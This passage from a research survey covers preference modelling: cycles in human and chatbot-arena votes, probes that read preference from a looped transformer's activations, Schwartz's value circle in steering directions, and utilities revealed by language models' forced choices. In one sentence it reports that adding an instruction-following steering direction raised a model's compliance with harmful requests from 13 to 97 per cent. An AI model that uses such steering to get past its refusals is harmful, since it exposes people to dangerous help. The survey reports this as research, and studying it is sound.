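| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Even the largest gain is not evidence of cycles, because extra coordinates could help a network learn in other ways. The gain also nearly disappears with the larger language model.

### Do people's choices form cycles?

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one person ranks three replies *A*, *B*, *C*, another *B*, *C*, *A*, and another *C*, *A*, *B*. Two of the three then prefer *A* to *B*, two prefer *B* to *C*, and two prefer *C* to *A*. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the Bradley–Terry assumption may fit one person's choices but not the pooled ones. Three arrows at 120 degrees to each other represent the group's preferences exactly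 if we shorten each arrow to a length of about 0.89. Giving each reply a single score can represent any one member's ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such scores can match the group's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle.

Cycles seem to be rare within one person's choices, though the evidence here doesn't involve choices between replies. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), people compared ways of dividing public money, and most chose transitively within each set of options.

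Xing looked for cyclic patterns in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The analysis treats each of the 32 chatbots as one item. A part of the log odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2 per cent of their variation (the weighted sum of their squares). Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and would reach 4.2 per cent less than one time in a hundred.

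This cyclic part is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. For example, majorities rank Xing's three replies *A* above *B* above *C*, but the log odds around the cycle add up to 2 instead of 0. Xing also notes that pooling votes from different people and different requests can by itself create cyclic patterns.

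A larger analysis of the same website suggests that the scores misstate the gaps between chatbots more than their order. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of one chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies only on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking of the chatbots. None of these studies found that ordinary judgements of replies run in a cycle, so one ordering may well be adequate for most purposes, but there is less support for an objective that depends on the size of the gaps.

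### What probes found in one language model

Whether a network's activations contain people's preferences is a separate question, as is what the network itself would choose. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data were conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic, in which a person had chosen between two final replies. Kirin ran the model on the conversation with each reply in turn and averaged its activations, or hidden states, over the last 384 tokens. This gave 2,048 numbers per reply after each of the four passes. Kirin fitted the probes on 32,000 pairs and tested them on another 8,000. These are the results for the last pass:

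| Readout | Preferred reply identified |
|---|---|
| Picking the longer reply | 51.8% |
| Linear probe trained on single replies | 60.8% |
| Linear probe trained on differences | 61.5% |
| Small network that scores each reply separately | 64.9% |
| Small network that reads both replies together | 65.6% |

Every readout beat the length rule, but each got at least a third of the pairs wrong. The human labels in this dataset are noisy, so no readout could reach 100 per cent accuracy.

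The probe trained on differences seems at first to test whether the preference exists only in the comparison. It can't, because of how linear functions work. If *w* is the probe's list of weights, then

*w* · (*h(A)* − *h(B)*) = *w* · *h(A)* − *w* · *h(B)*.

The right-hand side is a score for *A* minus a score for *B*, so the probe gives each reply its own score, however it was trained, and cannot represent a cycle. The two linear probes differ only in their training, and the 0.7-point difference between them could be chance. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also fitted linear probes to differences, in three families of language models, so its findings are about scores for single replies too. It found that some methods of preference training made preferred replies easier for a probe to separate from rejected ones, while others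 made them harder to separate.

The two small networks provide a real test. One computes *f(h(A))* − *f(h(B))*, with *f* non-linear, so it too gives each reply a score. The other computes half the difference *g(A, B)* − *g(B, A)*, where *g* takes both replies. Swapping the replies still flips the sign, but *g* can multiply an activation from one reply by an activation from the other, as the rule for rock-paper-scissors does.

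Before fitting either network, Kirin decided that reading both replies together would count as an advantage if the 95 per cent interval for the second network's lead was entirely above zero. If the interval was entirely below one point, Kirin would conclude that there was no advantage larger than that. The lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the question remained unresolved. Two secondary comparisons, one with all four passes and one with another version of Ouro, gave leads of −0.3 and 0.0 points, and both ruled out an advantage of more than one point.

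I doubt that these data could settle the question, even with a better network. Each item is a conversation with two replies, but a preference cycle needs at least three replies to the same request. Any set of choices between isolated pairs is compatible with one score per reply. The experiment can therefore show whether reading both replies helps a small network predict the choice, but not whether the underlying preferences can be captured by such scores.

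### How 95.2 per cent became 64.7

The first version of Kirin's paper, also from 2026, reached the much stronger conclusion that the model stores preference mainly as a comparison. It reported that a trained evaluator, a larger network that reads both replies, picked the preferred one 95.2 per cent of the time, and it gave figures of 84.5 per cent for a linear probe on differences and 21.75 per cent for a probe on single replies. The third version, from November 2026, withdraws that evidence.

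The 95.2 per cent came from the order of the replies. Kirin had trained the evaluator with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, which added 1.26 to its score on average. Suppose the content of two replies gave a score of −0.5, which favours the wrong one. With the preferred reply first, the total would be 0.76, which would count as correct. When Kirin reran the test on all 8,552 pairs, the evaluator scored 94.9 per cent with the preferred reply first and 19.2 per cent with it second. Averaging its scores over both orders removes the bias and gives 64.7 per cent.

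The new results depend on three controls:

1. **Score every pair in both orders.** The first version had checked that swapping the replies moved the score in the opposite direction. That check cannot detect a constant bias towards the first reply.
2. **Keep each pair on one side of the split between training and test data.** The first version had turned each pair into two rows, the difference and its negative, and divided the rows at random. The linear probe could therefore get a test row right by having learned its mirror image. The probe on single replies often met a test reply whose partner had the opposite label in training, and it tended to give both the same label, so it did worse than chance.
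3. **Keep the end of each conversation.** The two texts in a pair differ only in the final reply. In the second version, cutting long conversations at 384 tokens left 649 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and the scoring counted them all as errors. This lowered the accuracy of the probe on differences by four to five points.

Kirin did not apply the third control to the evaluator, which still cuts off the end of long conversations. The effect is small because the evaluator's limit is 1,024 tokens. This made only 68 test pairs identical, and leaving them out raises the evaluator's accuracy by 0.09 points. Sinha and colleagues also trained their probes on each difference and its negative, which is safe only if both rows stay on the same side of the split.

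The corrected study still has one author, one model family and one dataset. It compares the probes with simple rules but not with an untrained copy of Ouro, so some of the 61.5 per cent may come from information about the words that random weights would also preserve. It also includes no interventions, so it can't show whether Ouro uses the information the probes read. A more decisive test would need at least three replies to every request, with the same person comparing every pair more than once. Researchers could then check the human choices for cycles before looking for cycles in a network.

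## The circle of human values in a language model's activations

A person's choice between two replies doesn't show why they made it. One person may prefer a reply because it is kind, while another person prefers the same reply because it follows the rules. In 1992, the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of how such motives relate to one another.

Schwartz's values are broad goals, such as security, achievement and benevolence, arranged on a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who prioritise benevolence, the care of those close to them, also tend to prioritise universalism, which extends that care to everyone and to nature. Values on opposite sides conflict, as self-direction does with conformity. The original theory has ten values and a later version has nineteen. Researchers who study text often add one more to the nineteen.

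The evidence for the circle comes from how people's priorities vary together. *Value Faces* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of the values that people displayed in conversations. The correlation between the ratings of two values fell from 0.26 for neighbours on the circle to −0.17 for opposites. These correlations are small, so the circle describes a tendency with many exceptions.

The values form a relational structure with the relation "this pair is at least as compatible as that pair". A structure-preserving map could give each value a direction in a network's activations, so that more compatible pairs have higher cosines. Because the theory specifies the relation in advance, researchers cannot choose it to fit the activations. But the order of values around a circle doesn't determine whether one pair is closer than another pair elsewhere on the circle, so researchers have to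 add an assumption, usually that the values are equally spaced.

The circle represents how objectives relate to one another, but not outcomes. A model could reproduce it perfectly and still assign the same activations to a patient who consented and one who did not.

### Twenty directions and 190 angles

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, made the most detailed comparison between the circle and a model's activations. They assembled 26,428 examples covering 20 values. Each example has a question, an answer that supports one value, and an answer that is neutral about it. Most of the examples came from arguments that people had already labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers for these examples.

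For each value, the researchers sampled 200 examples and computed a steering direction. The simplest method, contrastive activation addition, subtracts the average activations for the neutral answers from the average for the supporting ones. Three other methods also start from the activations for contrasting answers. Another three instead search for a change in the activations that makes the model more likely to choose the supporting answer.

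Abootorabi and colleagues represented each method by the average shift it causes in the activations. They subtracted the mean of the 20 directions from each one and computed the cosine for all 190 pairs. On a circle with equal spacing, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted cosine is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table gives the rank correlation between the measured and predicted cosines. "Gain" is how many percentage points more often the steered model chose the supporting answer.

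| Method | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Gain | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From activations* | | | | |
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| *From behaviour* | | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
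| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| *No steering* | | | | |
| Raw activations for supporting answers | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

A correlation of 0.51 means that the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. A perfect correlation would be surprising, since even human questionnaire data form the circle only approximately. The paper reports a probability below 10⁻¹³ of getting 0.51 by chance, but this calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, which they aren't because each direction appears in 19 of them. Shuffling the values around the circle many times would give a fairer test. Chance is still unlikely to explain the result, because a fresh set of examples gave 0.45 and the second model gave similar results.

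The correlations were lower after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, the best method reached 0.33 and the raw activations 0.13. Correlations were higher in larger models, rising from 0.25 to 0.46 with contrastive activation addition as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. I wouldn't read much into smaller differences between models, because the paper reports two correlations for this method on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.50 in its comparison of methods and 0.37 in its comparison of models.

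### Control without the circle

On Qwen, OPT steered the model almost as well as sparse activation steering, yet its correlation with the circle doesn't differ reliably from zero. To see how this can happen, suppose the model's choice depends on a weighted sum of two activations, with weights 1 and 0. Adding (1, 5) or (1, −5) to the activations raises the sum by 1, although these two vectors have a cosine of −0.92. Both vectors affect the choice equally, so a method based only on the choice may give two compatible values nearly opposite directions.

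Steering directions can therefore control a model's behaviour without preserving the relations among values, and successful steering is not evidence that the directions preserve those relations. But the low correlations for OPT don't show that the model lacks this structure, since other methods found some of it in the same model.

The two kinds of method differ more on Llama, where the three best methods increased how often the model chose supporting answers by 18 to 20 points and the behaviour-based ones by only 6 to 8. ODESteer's directions matched the circle moderately well there, but its gain was no larger than those of the behaviour-based methods.

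The circle matters more for side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards one value at a time and measured the effect on the other 19. Some directions have strong effects on most values, and some values are easy to raise with most directions, so they subtracted the average effect for each direction and each value. If the remaining effects follow the circle, they should decline steadily from the target's neighbours to its opposites. A score of 1 means a perfectly steady decline over the ten possible distances. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the behaviour-based ones between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, while the behaviour-based ones had negative scores, meaning their effects tended to increase with distance from the target.

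The paper also argues that a method's match with the circle predicts these side effects better than its gain does, but the evidence is thin. Across 14 combinations of method and model, one measure of circle-like side effects correlated at 0.84 with the match and 0.78 with the gain. The 14 combinations are also not fully independent, since SphericalSteer starts from the same direction as contrastive activation addition.

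### Shared axes and opposed values

How researchers obtain a direction also affects whether they find the circle. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, computed two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values. One came from replies in which the model expressed the value unprompted, and the other from replies to an instruction to prioritise it. They then split each pair into a shared axis and a difference axis perpendicular to it.

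In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ten shared axes were arranged roughly as the theory predicts. The fit was good for Schwartz's four broad groups of values (an R² of 0.6 to 0.7) and better than chance for the ten separate values. The difference axes did not form a circle.

A likely reason is that the instruction adds much the same thing for every value. When Han and colleagues subtracted each value's unprompted direction from its prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Adding their average to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its compliance with harmful requests from 13 to 97 per cent on one test. The direction researchers get by telling a model to value security may therefore partly be a direction for following instructions.

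*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that values from the same broad group had similar directions in Llama-2-7b-chat, as the theory predicts, but so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with the human one. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) also reports a partial match, in a network trained to check whether actions fit stated values. The network's value vectors scored 0.75 out of 1 for circular order, and it may have confused achievement with self-direction.

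Schwartz's values may also be the wrong ones to look for in a model's behaviour. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the models' own outputs. They measured 33 models, each with 21 prompts, and derived five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. These factors fitted the models' outputs better than Schwartz's values on four of five measures. They also form a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, so a circular pattern is not specific to Schwartz's theory. A circular pattern is also easier to find with five factors, because they have only 12 possible circular orders.

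### What an angle can mean

Most of these findings depend on angles between directions, but a network's behaviour may not determine its angles. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a uniqueness theorem for the features in a network's last step. In this step, the network has a feature vector *f(x)* for the input *x* and a vector *g(y)* for each possible output *y*, such as the next word. The probability of *y* is proportional to the exponential of *f(x)* · *g(y)*. For two outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is therefore

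*f(x)* · (*g(y*₁*)* − *g(y*₂*)*).

Suppose a second network, with features *f*′ and output vectors *g*′, gives the same probabilities for every input. This quantity must then be the same in both networks for every pair of outputs. If there are *M* features, we can take *M* pairs of outputs whose differences are linearly independent in each network. That gives *M* equations for each input, and solving them gives

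*f*′*(x)* = *A f(x)*,

with the same invertible matrix *A* for every input. In the other direction, we can multiply the features by any invertible matrix and adjust the output vectors to compensate, and no probability changes.

The permitted changes are therefore all invertible linear maps. They preserve which objectives linear readouts can express, and they keep equal steps in the features equal, but they don't preserve angles. For example, if *A* sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), the cosine between the two directions rises from 0 to 0.71, although the network behaves exactly as before. By Suppes's test, then, the claim that two directions are perpendicular is not a claim about the network's behaviour.

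Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that steering directions and readout weights change differently. In the example, the features (*p*, *q*) become (*p* + *q*, *q*). The readout weights are now (1, −1) for *p* and (0, 1) for *q*. The cosine between the two readouts goes from 0 to −0.71, while the cosine between the steering directions goes from 0 to +0.71. Jin and colleagues used the weights of linear classifiers, while Han and colleagues used differences between averages, so two values could look opposed by one method and compatible by the other in the same activations.

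The theorem by Roeder and colleagues applies to the network's last step, whereas the experiments on values mostly used middle layers. Yao and colleagues show that the permitted changes depend on the place in the network. Within attention, a transformer compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and any invertible change to one set can be cancelled by a change to the other. Cosines between queries therefore depend on arbitrary details of the network's parameters. Abootorabi and colleagues took their directions from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Changes to queries and keys don't affect the stream, so they don't make angles there arbitrary. Models such as Llama also divide the stream by its overall size before each layer reads it. Rotations preserve that size and most other linear maps do not, so angles in the stream are less arbitrary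 than in the last step. They still may not measure how compatible two values are.

The side effects of steering are safer evidence because they don't depend on the coordinates. If we recode the activations and the steering vectors together, the model makes the same choices, so steering towards benevolence has the same effect on whether it chooses universalist answers.

### Choosing how to measure angles

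Every cosine depends on an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The best-known proposal for choosing it on principle is the causal inner product, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kiho Park and colleagues. They choose the rule so that concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, have perpendicular directions. In practice, researchers estimate it from the covariance matrix *Σ* of the model's output vectors:

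⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ *b*.

A linear map that changes the vectors also changes *Σ*, and the two changes cancel. Suppose the two coordinates in the example were originally uncorrelated, each with variance 1. After the recoding, the ordinary cosine between the two directions is 0.71, but the corrected cosine is still 0.

If *Σ* is instead the covariance of the activations over a collection of texts, the corrected cosine between steering directions *a* and *b* equals the correlation, across those texts, between the scores from two linear readouts with weights *Σ*⁻¹*a* and *Σ*⁻¹*b*. Schwartz's circle also comes from correlations, though across people instead of texts. Researchers could therefore use such readouts to score the same texts for all 20 values and check whether the correlations follow the circle. No invertible linear recoding of the activations would affect the result, but the choice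 of texts would. For example, two values might correlate positively in obituaries and negatively in election speeches.

Researchers still use the causal inner product, as in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), but have not settled on it. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it is defined for output vectors, which are the same for every input, and proposes a different inner product for activations, one that makes the basic components of a representation perpendicular. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) defends ordinary cosines by proving that, under certain hypotheses, they encode a feature's own geometry through the shortest paths along a curved surface.

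The first two proposals require researchers to decide which concepts or components should be perpendicular. Researchers can't use Schwartz's values to make that decision, because how those values relate to each other is in question.

### Topics that come up together

Even if the angles are accurate, they may have little to do with values. Texts about benevolence and texts about universalism share a vocabulary of helping and caring, so a model might place the two close together without representing anything about motives. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) shows that the circle can be recovered from the text of a values questionnaire without anyone's answers. The study used language networks to turn the questionnaire items into vectors, and the circle emerged from those vectors but not from random ones.

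The circle that Abootorabi and colleagues found may also come from the labels. Their main source had 9,324 arguments but produced 25,517 examples, because one argument could count towards several values. If two values share half of their examples, and the rest give perpendicular directions of the same length, the two averages have a cosine of 0.5 from the overlap alone. When they gave priority to arguments with a single label, which then made up about half of the examples, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse activation steering and from 0.22 to 0.12 for raw activations. They partly attribute the drop to the different mix of examples. The activation-based methods still did clearly better than the behaviour-based ones. Paraphrasing every question and answer barely affected contrastive activation addition, but a paraphrase keeps the topic, so this only rules out particular wordings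 as the source of the circle.

Topics can distort a direction. When Jin and colleagues asked a language model for texts about security, words such as "online", "digital" and "financial" were common in the texts that supported the value. In those texts, 22 of the 25 most frequent words were not among the most frequent in the opposing texts. Writing the opposing texts as close copies of the supporting ones reduced that number to 8.

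However, shared topics don't obviously predict a circle. People often discuss opposed values together, as when they argue over how much freedom to give up for safety. A model that represented only topics might therefore put security close to self-direction, as Jin and colleagues found, even though Schwartz's theory puts them far apart.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, compared the circle with a map of which values occur together. They trained a classifier to label sentences with 19 values, and penalised it during training for predicting values far from the correct ones on the circle. This helped no more than a penalty based on a randomly ordered circle. They then adjusted the final choice of labels without changing the classifier, favouring neighbours and discouraging opposites. Schwartz's order made the sets of labels more coherent, while a random order and the map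 of co-occurring values made almost no difference.

This suggests that the circle and co-occurrence are different structures, but the test favours the circle because its measure of coherence uses Schwartz's order. Label accuracy hardly changed (F1 of 0.294 instead of 0.293). The experiment also examined a classifier's labels rather than its activations.

Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that activations contain more than topics. Activations were far better than written descriptions at predicting how training on one value carried over to another. But the experiment did not use Schwartz's values, and nobody had placed the values it used on a circle in advance.

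A model could learn the circle faithfully from text, since people who hold compatible values presumably write about them in compatible ways. To do so, it must represent which goals are easy to pursue together, not only which are likely to be mentioned together. Pairs such as security and self-direction are the most informative test, because people constantly mention them together and often have to choose between them.

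## The preferences language models reveal in their own choices

A model could reproduce the circle of values, which describes how goals relate to one another, without favouring any outcome. To find out whether a language model has its own ranking of outcomes, researchers ask it to choose between them. They say a model "prefers" one outcome to another if it picks the first more often when offered both. This definition doesn't imply that the model has feelings, or that it acts on the preference when it isn't asked to choose.

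This research bears on whether a model encodes its own preferences and whether it keeps the distinctions that people's objectives depend on. As in the heated house example, either claim can be true without the other.

### Five hundred outcomes in pairs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order. Because the 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a sample, concentrating on pairs where the preference looked close.

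They then fitted a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It gives each outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². If the utilities of *x* and *y* vary independently, then

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ( (*μ(x)* − *μ(y)*) / √(*σ*²*(x)* + *σ*²*(y)*) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. With variances of 2, it does so 69 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model for human choices works in much the same way but has no separate variance for each item.

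Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had more coherent preferences. They were more decisive, and more often picked the same outcome when the order of the options changed. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign of completeness, although a complete ordering can contain any number of ties, so an indecisive model's preferences may also be complete. The higher-scoring models' preferences also contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, a random set of three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a model choosing at random. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models.

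The researchers gave the model one outcome description at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In larger models, the probe's utilities predicted choices almost as well as the ones fitted directly. Because the probe never receives two outcomes together, this result suggests that one score per outcome accounts for most of the model's choices.

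### Which scale the choices support

The rarity of cycles supports only an ordering. The Thurstone fit goes further and puts the means on an interval scale, but only if the noise is normal and independent. The scale is interval because the choice probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every mean, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

Lotteries provide a second way to infer the intervals between utilities, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should be an average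 over the possible candidates. This is a real test because the intervals inferred from noisy choices could have disagreed with those inferred from lotteries. But a small difference is weak evidence when the prizes have similar utilities. If the utilities are 1 and 1.4, any value between them is within 0.2 of the midpoint.

| Result | Scale it supports |
|---|---|
| Few cycles | Ordinal |
| Good Thurstone fit | Interval, if the assumptions about noise hold |
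| Lotteries valued at their average | Interval, as far as the errors are small |
| Accurate probe for utilities | The same scale as the utilities it predicts |

None of these results supports a ratio scale, so it makes no sense to say that a model values one outcome twice as much as another.

### Ten lives for one

The best-known result in the paper nevertheless looks like a ratio. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was apparently willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of different quantities *N* of each good *X* and fitted the curve

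*U*(*N* units of *X*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each good. The exchange rate comes from finding quantities of two goods with equal utility.

The exchange rate requires only an ordering of outcomes. If ten lives in one country are worth one in another, the two outcomes tie, and any change that preserves the order also preserves ties. With enough questions about different quantities, researchers could find the tie directly. The published calculation requires more than the ordering, because it fits a logarithmic curve to the utilities. Replacing each utility with its exponential would preserve the order, but a logarithmic curve fitted to the new numbers would generally give a different rate.

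The calculation can also make a weak preference look enormous. If two goods have the same slope *a*, one unit of the better good is worth

*e*^(difference in *b* / *a*)

units of the other. Suppose the difference in *b* is 0.46. With a slope of 1, the rate is 1.6 to 1. With a slope of 0.2, it is 10 to 1. If both variances are 1, the model picks the better good only 63 per cent of the time when the quantities are equal, whichever slope applies. A rate of ten to one may therefore mean that a model hardly responds to the number of lives, and not that it strongly favours one country.

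### Offering a neutral answer

Forced choices create another problem, because an indifferent model must still pick something. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders of the options. At $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car. They interpret the repeated "A" as a learned way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders counts it as an even split, and the utilities then predict held-out choices much better.

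Averaging is the right correction, but the interpretation goes further than the evidence. A constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would decide only the close comparisons. The bias towards the first reply in Kirin's evaluator worked this way.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of the same eleven countries used in the exchange-rate study. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

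If those answers reflect real indifference, all eleven countries should have the same utility, and the forced choices revealed only how the model breaks ties. But developers may have trained the model to give a neutral answer when asked to compare human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the neutral option but ask the model to choose between ten lives and one. A model that values all lives equally should pick the ten, whereas a model that avoids the subject should stay neutral.

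The two teams also differ on how stable the answers are. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them after long software logs, but they kept the forced choice throughout. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation of human answers across countries. A model's utilities may therefore be stable within one format but differ between formats.

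### When one ordering is not enough

Other critics accept forced choices but doubt that a single ordering explains them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items. The models chose which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car.

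Their test uses a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. If *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, each at least half the time, then *A* must beat *C* at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. Any model that gives each item one score and adds the same kind of noise to every item meets this condition. The language models violated it by more than sampling error could explain in nearly every case, and in every case when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

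These violations don't by themselves refute the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because it allows each outcome its own variance. Suppose the mean utilities of *A*, *B* and *C* are 2, 1 and 0, and the variance is 15.875 for *A* and 0.125 for the others. Then *A* beats *B* 60 per cent of the time, *B* beats *C* 98 per cent of the time, and *A* beats *C* only 69 per cent of the time. This breaks the stronger condition, although a single ordering explains the choices. No set of variances can produce a cycle of majorities, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle from GPT-OSS-20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

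A language model may contain several orderings and use one or another for each answer. Its choices could then be cyclic even if no single ordering is, much as a group of voters can have cyclic preferences when no member does. A mixture of orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single one. In the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1-14B's choices required the equivalent of about five equally common orderings, while Gemma-4-31B's required only one. Some orderings probably reflect inconsistent knowledge or guesswork rather than values, because OLMo-3-7B's answers about city populations also required about five, even though that question has one correct ranking.

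The low rate of cycles in the earlier study is compatible with these results. Its 500 outcomes varied widely, so most random pairs were probably easy to choose between, whereas two jokes or two strangers may be nearly tied.

Models' answers are more reliable about which option is better than about how much better it is. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also offered two priced options and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. Suppose two flights each cost $250, and a model answers that the person would pay up to $300 for the first and $400 for the second. The second price would then have to rise by $100 to make the person indifferent.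 If the model instead answers $40, no single set of dollar values fits its answers, although all of them favour the second flight.

Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers, so random variation between calls can't explain the large inconsistencies they found, especially between the two types of question. The experiment tested a model's estimates of somebody else's preferences, so it bears directly on whether people can use a model's numbers to state their own objectives. The results suggest that people should be wary of any objective that depends on the size of the gaps between those numbers.

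### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A ranking obtained from a model's choices may have little influence on its other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But these questions still asked the models to choose, so they do not test whether the ranking influences other kinds of behaviour.

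Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6).

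Urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred entry 76.8 per cent of the time, so they could have done better. They also wrote worse entries when told that winning would fund something harmful. The differences in their own rankings of outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of their entries, possibly because most of the outcomes were lives saved in one group or another, so both options in a pair were good causes.

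### A direction for preferred tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in activations using choices with immediate consequences. They showed a model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

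| Correlation with the model's utilities | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Tasks on a topic left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A probe could score well just by detecting the type of task. To check for this, the researchers trained another probe on vectors from a separate text encoder, which represent the task's content but not the model's response to it. This probe did worse, particularly on new topics.

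Changing the context while keeping the task the same gives better evidence. When the researchers told the model in a prompt that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, changes in the probe's scores correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95 on the relevant tasks. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character fascinated or bored by a subject. The task on that subject showed the largest change in score out of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

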